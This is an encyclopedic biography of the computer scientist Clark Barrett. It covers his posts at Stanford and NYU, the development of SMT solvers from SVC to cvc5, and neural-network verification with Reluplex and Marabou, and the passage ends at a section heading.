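# Clark Barrett: career and work, from SMT solvers to neural network verification and AI-assisted proof

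## Career and posts: Stanford, New York University and the return to Stanford

Clark Barrett is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on automated reasoning, which uses computer programs to find or check logical proofs. He helped create satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a method for deciding logical formulas automatically, and later helped apply it to neural networks. Much of this work is unrelated to AI, and many of its users design chips or look for bugs in ordinary software. Readers interested in AI safety are more likely to know him through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which he has co-directed since 2019, or through Reluplex, an early program for proving facts about neural networks. In 2026 he co-founded &Truth, a verification company.

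### Proofs, tests and solvers

Formal verification means using mathematical logic to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case covered by a mathematical model of it. Testing every case is often impractical. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Engineers therefore test a sample, and wrong answers outside it go unnoticed. A proof covers every pair, just as a proof about triangles covers every triangle without anyone measuring them. But it applies only to the model, so if the model leaves out overheating or manufacturing defects, the proof does too.

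Someone also has to write the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, and it is easy to get wrong. If a programmer requires only that a sorting routine's output be in ascending order, a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list meets the specification. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even a sound proof guarantees only what the specification states.

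Automated reasoning uses computers to find or check proofs, a task that is far too large to do by hand for a large chip or program. In the workshop slides *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Barrett (2022) began the field's history in 1928 with David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, the question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of formal logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none could. Researchers have since looked for narrower classes of statements that a machine can decide, or can at least decide often enough to be useful.

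One such class is SAT, short for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)" is true if a is false and b is true. With "and (a or not b)" added, no choice works. To verify a circuit, an engineer writes a formula that is true when the circuit violates its specification on a given input. The engineer then gives it to a solver, a program that finds values making a formula true or reports that none exist. Any values it finds are a counterexample, an input on which the circuit violates its specification. If none exist, the circuit meets the specification on every input.

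SMT extends SAT to formulas about numbers, arrays, functions and other data. Under the rules of arithmetic, the statements x > y, y > z and z > x cannot all be true, but in plain SAT each is a bare label, so nothing prevents all three from being true together. An SMT solver therefore adds to SAT one or more theories, each a set of rules fixing the meaning of symbols for one kind of data. Engineers can often spell out the arithmetic bit by bit instead and use SAT alone. The reason to avoid this, Barrett (2008) explained in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a talk to the National Science Foundation, is that people design systems at a higher level than single bits, and translating those designs into bits can take a lot of resources.

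### Doctorate, a chip-verification company and New York

Barrett came to these problems through hardware. He earned his doctorate at Stanford under David Dill, a specialist in the formal verification of system designs who later worked with him on neural networks too. The first papers in his own list, *Clark Barrett's Publications*, date from 1996. One was about automatically generating invariants, statements that stay true at every step of a machine's operation, to help verify processors. Another was about checking formulas that mix several theories, which became the subject of his dissertation. In 1998, while still a doctoral student, he shared a best paper award at the Design Automation Conference for a method of deciding formulas about arithmetic on fixed-length strings of bits, the form in which chips store numbers.

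Barrett received his PhD in 2003. His dissertation was titled *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry, *Clark Wayne Barrett*. According to Stanford University's profile, *Clark Barrett*, it introduced the technique now called SMT. That is generous, since several groups reached the idea at about the same time, and many people shared the 2021 award for founding the field.

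Barrett also worked in industry, at 0-In Design Automation (pronounced "zero-in"), an assertion-based verification company that opened in San Jose in 1996. An assertion is a small specification that a designer writes into the description of the chip, for example that a buffer never receives new data while it is full. Software can then watch for violations while engineers simulate the chip, or try to prove that no violation is possible. This appeals to chip makers because engineers can start with the few things that worry them most, without having to specify the whole design first.

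Stanford credits Barrett with helping to build one of the first tool sets of this kind to succeed in industry. In publicity for a new product, 0-In Design Automation claimed twelve of the fifteen largest electronics companies as users. In June 2004, Mentor Graphics, a larger company that made chip-design software, announced that it would buy 0-In (Mentor Graphics, 2004). Mentor later became part of Siemens.

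Barrett's first long academic post was at the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences, New York University's center for mathematics and computer science, where he became an associate professor. He was probably promoted no earlier than about 2007, when he received a National Science Foundation CAREER award, a grant reserved for faculty who are untenured when they apply.

Six doctoral students finished under him there, by the count of the Mathematics Genealogy Project:

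- Yeting Ge (2010)
- Igor Chikanian (2011)
- Christopher Conway (2011)
- Dejan Jovanović (2012)
- Timothy King (2014)
- Kshitij Bansal (2016)

The project has no entries for Barrett's later students at Stanford, so the count of six covers only his students at New York University.

### Back at Stanford, with Google and Amazon on the side

Barrett moved to Stanford in 2016. He was a visiting scientist at Google from 2015 to 2017.

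Barrett is now Professor (Research) of Computer Science at Stanford, a title used for a separate line of faculty who mainly do research and do not hold tenure. In keeping with that role, the twelve courses on his Stanford profile for 2024–25 were all individual supervision, such as thesis work or independent projects. The profile also listed Samuel Akinwande as his doctoral student, and Robert Moss and Alex Ozdemir as students he co-supervised with a colleague.

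Since 2023 Barrett has also been an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing division, a role in which academics work on Amazon's technical problems while keeping their university posts. Amazon Science's page *Clark Barrett* lists three earlier Amazon research awards, one in 2020 for work on testing SMT solvers and two in 2021. One of the 2021 projects aimed to integrate the solver cvc5 more smoothly with Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and the other aimed to spread hard SMT problems across many cloud machines.

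According to Amazon's article *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, a meeting between the company's scientists and Stanford researchers led to cvc5, which now powers about a billion automated checks a day at Amazon Web Services. Amazon has funded Barrett's research, come to depend on cvc5 and taken him on as a Scholar. This is good evidence that the work is useful, but Amazon's interest in it is a reason to look for users with less at stake when judging how useful it is.

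### The Center for Automated Reasoning

Barrett helps run two Stanford research centers. He has been the sole director of one of them, the Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur), since 2021. Its stated mission is to advance automated reasoning through new theory and algorithms, "world-class tools" and solutions to practical problems.

The Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning is a small group. Its *People* page lists three professors besides Barrett: Subhasish Mitra and Caroline Trippel, who work in computer science and electrical engineering, and the philosopher Thomas Icard. It also lists three research scientists (Aina Niemetz, Mathias Preiner and Nestan Tsiskaridze), two postdoctoral researchers and twelve doctoral students. A center that maintains software for outside users needs permanent research scientists more than most university departments do, because students graduate and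 leave.

Companies pay for part of this through an industrial affiliate program, a standard Stanford arrangement in which firms pay a yearly fee for contact with researchers and students. Any company may join under the rules in Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs*. Centaur's first sponsors, in 2022, were Amazon and three software firms, AdaCore, Certora and VMware. AdaCore and Certora also sell verification tools.

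### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety is broader, and Barrett is one of three co-directors. The other two, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer, both come from aeronautics and astronautics: Gao works on navigation and Kochenderfer on decisions under uncertainty. Kiana Jafari, the executive director, handles operations and industry partnerships. (The center has no connection with the San Francisco nonprofit of almost the same name.)

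The Stanford Center for AI Safety began much closer to Barrett's own field. In an early document for companies, it presented a team of four professors: Barrett, Dill, Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh, who designs algorithms for robots and other autonomous systems that interact with people. Barrett and Dill were specialists in formal verification. The first of the center's three topics was formal techniques; the others were learning and control, and transparency. Its mission was to develop "rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems" and to establish confidence in how they behave.

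By about 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety had fifteen professors, among them a legal scholar and a physician. In October 2026 its *Our People* page listed twenty-one, counting the three directors. All four original professors were still there, with Dill and Sadigh as affiliated faculty, and Dill was by then emeritus. The newcomers included a psychiatrist, Nina Vasan, and a political philosopher, Rob Reich.

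The center's program widened as its faculty grew. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies, lists five research areas: verification, testing and certification; autonomous systems; the safety of large language models and similar systems; human oversight of AI; and governance. The center's stated mission now includes education and policy as well as research. Barrett still leads the center, but proof has become one of its many approaches. Most of what its members publish on language models or mental health does not draw on SMT, so the center's output is not a reliable guide to Barrett's own research.

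Both centers sell membership by level. The fees and main benefits in 2026, from the safety center's prospectus and its *Industry Affiliates Program* page and from the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning's *Platinum Members*, were these:

| Center and level | Fee per year | What a company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, Gold | $100,000 | Annual retreat, seminars, student recruiting, high priority for bug fixes and new features |
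| Automated Reasoning, Platinum | $200,000 | The same with top priority, plus faculty visits and a place for a visiting scholar |
| AI Safety, Supporter | $50,000 | Annual summit, talks, logo display |
| AI Safety, Associate | $150,000 | Also student recruiting, a yearly meeting with faculty and one research theme |
| AI Safety, Strategic | $300,000 | Also a second theme, more faculty meetings and support for a named scholar or project |

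Centaur's members get priority for bug fixes, as customers for its software would. The safety center instead offers its members contact and some say over research. Its associate and strategic members may also send a visiting scholar for a further $75,000.

In its prospectus, the safety center promises strategic members "direct influence on research direction". Members may ask that extra money go to a particular topic or professor, but the program's director, who at Centaur is Barrett, decides. Both centers make results from member funding public and intend to release their software as open source. These rules keep sponsors from burying a result but do less to stop them from shaping which questions researchers take up.

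In February 2026, the safety center listed Torc Robotics and Accenture as core members. It also listed two federal funders, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and other sponsors including Ford, Siemens, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the list.

### Honors and the named chair

After his CAREER award in 2007, Barrett received a Software Quality Innovation Award from IBM in 2008 and the Haifa Verification Conference's award in 2010. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists, named him a Distinguished Scientist in 2014. In January 2025 it announced him as a Fellow in its class of 2024, "for contributions to the theory, implementation, and application of SMT solving". The citation does not mention his work on neural networks, for which he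 had already shared the Computer Aided Verification conference's 2024 award. He had shared the same award in 2021 for SMT.

He also holds an endowed chair, and his current title is almost certainly Corbel Professor (Research) of Computer Science. In May 2026, Stanford University's list *Endowed Positions at Stanford* had him as the Mizuki Asano and Thomas McGrath Professor and included no Corbel professorship among the engineering school's chairs. His homepage, *Clark Barrett*, gave the Corbel title by August, and the Stanford School of Engineering's page *Clark Barrett* and Stanford Computer Science's *Faculty by Research Focus* both gave it in November. The change therefore seems to have come in the middle of 2026.

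## SMT solvers: from the dissertation to cvc5

Barrett's work on SMT began with processors. His adviser, David Dill, and Jerry Burch had devised a way to prove that a processor design behaves as its specification requires. In the specification, a simple machine finishes each instruction before it starts the next, while the real design may have several under way at once. A function Abs translates any state of the real design into the matching state of the simple machine. If Fᵢ is one step of the real design and Fₛ one step of the simple machine, the design is correct when

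Fₛ(Abs(q)) = Abs(Fᵢ(q))

for every state q. Translating a state and then taking a step must give the same result as taking a step and then translating.

This equation involves registers, memories and sums, but SAT has only true-or-false variables. Burch and Dill left out much of the detail by using uninterpreted functions, symbols whose only rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs. If the real design and the simple machine contain the same multiplier, f(x, y) can stand for it in both, and the proof doesn't have to cover how multiplication works. Harder designs needed more, so Dill's group added arithmetic, arrays (which can model memory) and strings of bits to its program, the Stanford Validity Checker (SVC), and released it to the public in 1998. One team of users applied it to a car's airbag controller.

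The group had combined the theories in SVC in a "somewhat ad hoc way", as Barrett (2003) put it in *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories*, and some of the theories did not meet the program's own requirements. The group therefore became less confident that SVC's answers were right, a serious problem for a program used to check other systems. Barrett's dissertation came out of the attempt to rebuild SVC.

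### Combining theories

Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen had published a general method for combining theories in 1979. Each theory keeps its own decision procedure, and the procedures exchange equalities between the variables they share. The theories must share no symbols except the equals sign and must meet a technical condition about infinite domains, but many useful theories qualify.

In *Deciding Combinations of Theories*, Shostak (1984) offered a single procedure for all the theories, so each new one needed only a little code. Each theory has to supply a canonizer, which rewrites equal terms into identical form, and a routine that solves equations for one of their variables. For example, given x + 3y − 2z = 1 and x − y − 6z = 1, the procedure solves the first equation for x, substitutes the result into the second, and gets y = −z and x = 1 + 5z. If the formula also includes y + x ≠ x − z,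 both sides reduce to 1 + 4z, so the formula is contradictory.

Shostak's method was easier to implement and had a reputation for speed, but it covered fewer theories and the original paper contained several errors. Barrett showed that Shostak's method is a special case of the Nelson-Oppen method and designed a framework in which each theory can use whichever method suits it.

The dissertation also contains a proof, about 130 pages long, that any answer the framework gives is correct, though it doesn't show that the framework always finishes. Barrett called the proof by far the hardest part of the work and doubted that a verified algorithm alone justified years of effort. He still concluded that nothing else is as effective as verification for code that is complex or has to be correct.

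### How the search works

Theory combination deals with a list of facts that must all be true at once. Real formulas also contain "or", so a program has to search through the alternatives. SVC did this with its own rules for which case to try first, and a small change to a formula could make the search much longer. SAT solvers had meanwhile become very good at this kind of search. Barrett, Dill and Stump used Chaff, a SAT solver from Princeton, to do it in *Checking Satisfiability of First-Order Formulas by Incremental Translation to SAT* (2002).

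A small example shows how the parts work together. Take three statements about numbers x and y and an uninterpreted function f: x ≤ y, y ≤ x, and (f(x) ≠ f(y) or x < y). The solver first replaces each basic statement with a true-or-false label:

- a stands for x ≤ y
- b stands for y ≤ x
- c stands for f(x) = f(y)
- d stands for x < y

The formula becomes "a and b and (not c or d)", which a SAT solver can handle. The search then goes like this:

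1. The SAT solver has to make a and b true. For the third statement it tries the first branch and makes c false, which means f(x) ≠ f(y).
2. The arithmetic procedure receives x ≤ y and y ≤ x, derives x = y, and passes that equality to the procedure for functions.
3. Equal inputs give equal outputs, so f(x) = f(y), which contradicts the branch. The solver records the conflict as a new clause, "not a or not b or c".
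4. Since a and b are true, the new clause makes c true. The original formula then requires d, so the SAT solver moves to the second branch, x < y.
5. The arithmetic procedure finds that x < y and y ≤ x cannot both hold. The solver adds the clause "not b or not d".
6. Now b requires d to be false, and the rest of the formula requires it to be true. No branch is left, so the three statements cannot all hold.

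The new clauses need to be short. If the SAT solver had also set d to false in step 1, and the solver had recorded all four labels as the conflict, it would have had to refute the same branch again with d true. With n irrelevant labels there can be 2ⁿ such repeats. CVC, the group's successor to SVC, could already produce proofs, so Barrett and colleagues had it track which facts each contradiction depended on and put only those into the clause. This typically added about 20% to the running time.

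They also had to decide when to check the SAT solver's choices against the theories. The simplest design waits until the SAT solver has a complete solution. On one processor problem, this design took 6,158 rounds and 792 seconds, even with short clauses. Checking after every decision cut the time to 3.22 seconds.

Some standard SAT techniques turned out to be unsafe. A SAT solver can normally set a label to true if its negation never appears in the formula, because this does no harm. But setting the label for x < y to true rules out y ≤ x, which the SAT solver handles as an unrelated label, so the group had to switch that rule off.

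The group tested the design on twelve processor problems. CVC with Chaff was faster than CVC alone on eleven of them, and it solved three that CVC alone had not finished in 10,000 seconds. It was faster than SVC on eight, and the other four came from a set of old problems that the group had used to tune SVC. On a problem containing a known bug, the group's own rule for choosing the next label took 833 seconds, while Chaff's built-in rule took 11.4.

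### Who introduced SMT?

Barrett's dissertation was one of several works that described the design SMT solvers later used, though his Stanford biography credits it with introducing SMT.

Methods for combining theories were more than twenty years old by then. The new idea was to have a fast SAT solver direct the search, and Barrett and his colleagues named two other groups that had pursued it. Cormac Flanagan, Rajeev Joshi and James Saxe at Compaq had independently developed a very similar method, with a more sophisticated way of producing conflict clauses. Leonardo de Moura, Harald Rueß and Maria Sorea at the research institute SRI had developed another. Both prototypes checked the theories only after finding a complete solution, and neither group had reported running times, so the Stanford system may well have been the most practical of the three. However, its method of finding short clauses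 came out of a conversation with Flanagan.

The Computer Aided Verification conference took the same view when it gave its 2021 award for the foundations of SMT. It dated the breakthrough to 2002 and attributed it to "a number of research groups" working independently (CAV, 2021). The 21 recipients, who shared a $10,000 prize, include Barrett, Dill and Stump; de Moura and Rueß from the SRI group; Alessandro Cimatti and Roberto Sebastiani from Trento; and Randal Bryant, who had worked on translating formulas into SAT before solving them. Flanagan, Joshi and Saxe, who also had the idea, are not on the list.

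Barrett also shares credit with others at Stanford. His dissertation's chapter on SAT largely repeats his paper with Dill and Stump, and he wrote that Stump was responsible for most of CVC's code.

Stump was also first author of an earlier paper with Barrett and colleagues, *A Decision Procedure for an Extensional Theory of Arrays* (2001). It presents a method for deciding formulas about arrays, with a proof that the method is correct. "Extensional" means that two arrays count as equal if they hold the same value at every position. The Symposium on Logic in Computer Science gave the paper a Test-of-Time award in 2021.

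### From SVC to cvc5

CVC stands for Cooperating Validity Checker, and its descendants have kept the initials for more than twenty years.

| Solver | First paper | Main builders | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVC | 1996 | Barrett, Dill, Jeremy Levitt | Several theories in one program |
| CVC | 2002 | Stump, Barrett, Dill | SAT solver runs the search; sounder combination of theories |
| CVC Lite | 2004 | Barrett, Sergey Berezin | New implementation that other programs could call as a library |
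| CVC3 | 2007 | Barrett, Cesare Tinelli | More theories; support for the common SMT-LIB format |
| CVC4 | 2011 | Eight authors at New York University and Iowa | Written again from scratch |
| cvc5 | 2022 | Sixteen authors at five universities | New proof system, bit-vector solver and programming interfaces |

Tinelli, a professor at the University of Iowa, has been Barrett's main partner since CVC3. Barrett wrote the 2011 paper on CVC4 with colleagues including three of his doctoral students in New York (Christopher Conway, Dejan Jovanović and Timothy King) and Andrew Reynolds, who is still on the team at Iowa. They wanted an architecture that would last, and it has, since cvc5 builds on CVC4's code.

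The new name, now in lower case, partly marks a change of developers. Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues (2022) write in *cvc5* that most of them were new. Haniel Barbosa works at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, and Aina Niemetz and Mathias Preiner work at Stanford.

cvc5 is built around the same loop as the example above. A modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat proposes truth values, and the theory solvers check them. While a solution is partial, the theory solvers may run only quick checks. Once it is complete, they must either determine whether it is consistent or supply a new clause that splits the problem further. This keeps most of the benefit of early checking without requiring a full check at every step.

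The developers compared cvc5 with CVC4 and with Z3, Microsoft's widely used solver, on 379,750 problems. Each solver had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 20 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 346,638 | 91.3% |
| CVC4 | 342,559 | 90.2% |
| Z3 | 340,819 | 89.7% |

The three solvers never gave conflicting answers. cvc5 had a small lead overall and came first in only eight of the eighteen categories, with CVC4 and Z3 taking five each. The comparison probably favored cvc5 and CVC4, because Barbosa and colleagues ran their own two solvers with settings prepared for competitions, which try several strategies in turn on some kinds of problem, and they mention no such settings for Z3.

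### A common language and a competition

Nobody could have run that comparison in 2002. Each solver had its own input language, and Barrett, Dill and Stump had to give up on one comparison because they could not translate a rival's test problems. SMT-LIB, an initiative that Tinelli and Silvio Ranise started in 2003, fixed this. It defines a common language for formulas, gives each standard theory an exact meaning, and maintains a public library of problems, many of them from industry. In SMT-LIB the example above looks like this:

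```
(set-logic QF_UFLRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(declare-fun f (Real) Real)
(assert (<= x y))
(assert (<= y x))
(assert (or (not (= (f x) (f y))) (< x y)))
(check-sat)
```

The first line specifies the theories the solver will need, here uninterpreted functions and linear arithmetic on real numbers. "QF" stands for "quantifier-free", meaning that the formula contains no "for all" or "there exists". Any solver that supports this logic should answer "unsat", so users can switch solvers, including away from cvc5, without rewriting their problems. The Haifa Verification Conference gave Barrett an award in 2010 for this kind of community work. He shared the award talk, *The SMT-LIB Initiative and the Rise of SMT*, with de Moura, Ranise, Stump and Tinelli.

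Barrett also helped found SMT-COMP, a competition that has run solvers on SMT-LIB problems since 2005. Solvers have improved quickly. In the talk slides *Automated Reasoning and the future of Formal Methods*, Barrett (2019) counted 3,100 problems about strings of bits that no solver could solve in 2010. By 2017, solvers had solved all but 200 of them, more than 2,000 in under a second.

In SMT-COMP results from August 2025, cvc5 was strong on problems with quantifiers. It won the division for quantified formulas that combine equality with machine arithmetic, *Equality_MachineArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), solving 5,168 of 8,931 problems against 2,695 for the next solver, SMTInterpol. It also won *Equality (Single Query Track)*, solving 1,714 of 4,426 problems and running out of time on the rest. Problems with quantifiers are often undecidable in general, so a solver can win a division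 while leaving most of its problems unsolved.

Other solvers did better than cvc5 in other contests. SMTInterpol beat cvc5 by 1,798 to 1,795 in *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)*, and Yices2 solved all 3,821 problems in *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)*. In *AUFBV (Single Query Track)*, which covers quantified formulas about arrays, functions and strings of bits, Bitwuzla solved 528 of 761 problems and cvc5 solved 214. Niemetz and Preiner, two of cvc5's main developers, also developed Bitwuzla. cvc5 gave no wrong answers in any of these five contests.

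### Proofs that another program can check

A wrong answer matters most when the solver reports that no solution exists. If it reports a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values into the formula. "Unsatisfiable" is harder to check, and in verification it is usually the answer people want, because it means the system has no counterexample. Barrett pointed out in the 2019 slides that users have to trust that answer unless the solver also produces a proof that a separate program can check. For the example above, the proof would list the two conflicts and the rules of arithmetic and equality behind them.

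The checker can be far smaller than the solver, so there is less code to trust. Developers also learn that they have a bug when a check fails, and a company can keep the proof as evidence for an auditor.

Producing such proofs is hard because solvers use many shortcuts. cvc5 can run 34 kinds of simplification before the search starts, and each one needs its own justification. CVC4's proof system was incomplete, so the developers built a new one. They wanted the extra work of producing a proof to grow no faster than the solving time, and checking to be inherently easier than solving. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (2022) reported an acceptable slowdown and better coverage than earlier approaches.

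But cvc5 solved fewer quantifier-free problems in linear integer arithmetic than CVC4, 8,619 compared with 8,778. Barbosa and colleagues attribute the drop to changes made for proof support.

cvc5 can write its proofs in several formats. One of them works with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every step, although in 2022 this covered only some of cvc5's theories.

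### Access rules at Amazon

The largest known user of cvc5 is Amazon Web Services. Its customers write access policies, which are rules about who may do what with which data, and these become hard to read as exceptions pile up. Amazon's tool Zelkova turns a policy into a formula. To check whether a stranger could read a company's files, it uses a solver to search for a request from outside the company that the policy would allow. If no such request exists, the policy keeps strangers from reading the files.

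Policies match names against patterns, so this work relies heavily on reasoning about text. Barrett's publication list includes a 2014 paper on a solver for strings and regular expressions. CVC4 was the current version at the time.

Amazon runs about a billion checks a day, or roughly 11,600 a second. At that rate the typical check has to be very quick, so a contest with a 20-minute limit is a poor guide to what matters most to Amazon. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the checks found a mistake.

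Two of the center's other sponsors also use Barrett's solvers. Certora uses them to verify programs that run on blockchains, and AdaCore uses them in its SPARK tools for safety-critical software. The proof assistant Isabelle is a more independent example. Its Sledgehammer tool passes goals to cvc5's predecessor and other provers, and users can choose whichever works best.

### Finding bugs in chips with Symbolic QED

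Writing the specification is often the hardest part of verification for an engineer. Barrett and his Stanford colleague Subhasish Mitra found a way to verify processors without writing most of the specification.

They started from Quick Error Detection (QED), a testing method from Mitra's group. In the version Barrett described, QED splits a processor's 32 registers in half, and its memory too. A test runs its instructions on the first half, repeats them on the second, and compares the two. If register 1 and its partner, register 17, hold different values, the chip has a bug. QED catches errors sooner than ordinary tests do, but it can still miss bugs, and hundreds of instructions may run after an error before the test detects it.

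Symbolic QED searches through all possible tests instead of running chosen ones. It uses bounded model checking, in which a solver looks for any sequence of steps, up to a given length, that leads to a violation. The two halves start out matching, the chip runs some instructions and then their duplicates, and the solver looks for a case where the halves no longer match. It finds the shortest such sequence, which makes it much easier for an engineer to work out what went wrong.

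The specification is that running the same instructions twice should give the same result. It is almost the same for every processor, and an engineer does not have to describe what each instruction is supposed to do. The check misses some bugs. If an adder always gives the same wrong sum for the same two numbers, the two results will match. The search also covers sequences only up to the length the solver can handle.

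A paper on the method won the best paper award at the International Test Conference in 2015, while Barrett was still in New York. He, Mitra, David Lin and Eshan Singh received a US patent on it in 2020, according to Stanford University. By then the method had moved from finished chips to designs not yet manufactured, and Barrett's list includes a 2019 industrial case study on microcontrollers for cars.

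## Verifying neural networks: Reluplex and Marabou

In 2017 Barrett and four colleagues applied SMT methods to neural networks. A network's behavior depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, rather than on written rules. Training software adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples, and its engineers then rely on it to do well on other inputs. Verifying the network means determining whether its output has a given property for every input in a given region.

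### Two phases per neuron

Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Without it, the network would be a set of linear equations, which the simplex algorithm, a standard method since the 1940s, solves quickly. ReLU has two phases and is linear within each, but not overall.

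Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

To prove that y ≤ 1, a verifier asserts the opposite, y > 1, and looks for an x that makes it true.

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x. Since x is at most 1, y > 1 is impossible.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

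With n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst cases. Their proof turns a SAT formula into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU is therefore enough to express "or", and a fast method for verifying all networks would also solve all SAT problems fast.

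### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

An ordinary SMT solver can express each ReLU as an "or" between its two phases, but then it may have to search through every combination of phases. Katz and colleagues instead added ReLU to the theory of arithmetic and extended simplex to handle it. Simplex starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break the limits on some variables, and it repairs those violations one at a time. Reluplex uses two variables for each ReLU, one for the input sum and one for the output, and likewise allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily.

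Their worked example uses the small network above. Is there an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1?

1. All the variables start at 0. That is too low for y, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it also raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The sum going into h₁ is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so Reluplex raises that sum to 0.5.
4. This sum is just x, so x becomes 0.5. The sum going into h₂ becomes −0.5, h₂ stays at 0, and nothing is left to repair.

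The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and Reluplex found it without considering the phases separately. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable as it runs, and if those limits show that the sum entering a ReLU must be positive, only one phase remains for that ReLU. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs determined the phases of all the others.

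### The ACAS Xu experiment

The team tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and others trained neural networks to replace the table, and the final set of 45 took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, while earlier verification tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

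Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, six of them on a single network and the others on many. Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 produced a counterexample and five ran out of time. These were some of the results:

| Property | Result | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
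| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With the other aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
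| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample to the last property revealed a real fault in the network, whose output for that input did not match the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row came from a mistake in the specification. The networks' behavior was acceptable in those cases because they are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

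The team also compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three in about a second each, and the SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Z3 and Barrett's own CVC4 answered none. Every question had a counterexample, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast the tools prove that none exists. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, which is faster than the exact arithmetic the SMT solvers used.

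Katz, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, was the first author. Julian and Kochenderfer had helped build the networks, and Barrett and Dill had long experience with SMT. All five shared the 2024 award of the Computer Aided Verification conference for developing an algorithm that "successfully applied computer-aided verification techniques to real-world deep neural networks". The networks came from an actual aviation project, but they were an early prototype, so "real-world" is a little generous.

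### Marabou

Reluplex was a proof of concept built on an existing simplex solver. Its successor, Marabou, came out in 2019 with its own simplex engine and support for other piecewise-linear functions. It could also use the structure of the whole network to tighten bounds on neuron values, and split the input region across many processors. Marabou's project page, *Neural Network Verification*, lists thirteen authors, with Katz first and Barrett last. One of them, Haoze Wu, was Barrett's doctoral student until 2024 and became the tool's main developer after Katz moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

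On 180 ACAS Xu problems, Marabou with four processor cores was generally slower than ReluVal, a rival verifier that relied more heavily on the network's layout. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average and solved every problem within two hours.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the next version, in which the Reluplex procedure is no longer the default. Its replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how much the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce that total to zero. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 problems from earlier applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Reluplex is still used, however, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

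Researchers have also used Marabou outside aviation. One group looked for infinite loops in a robot's navigation by linking several copies of its network, one per time step, and checking whether the robot could return to its starting state. Marabou found loops that other search methods missed, and the group later saw such loops in the physical robot. Another group checked whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on shared computers, could move ahead in the queue by misstating what their jobs needed. For most of the job profiles they could not, but Marabou found exceptions.

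### Checking the verifier

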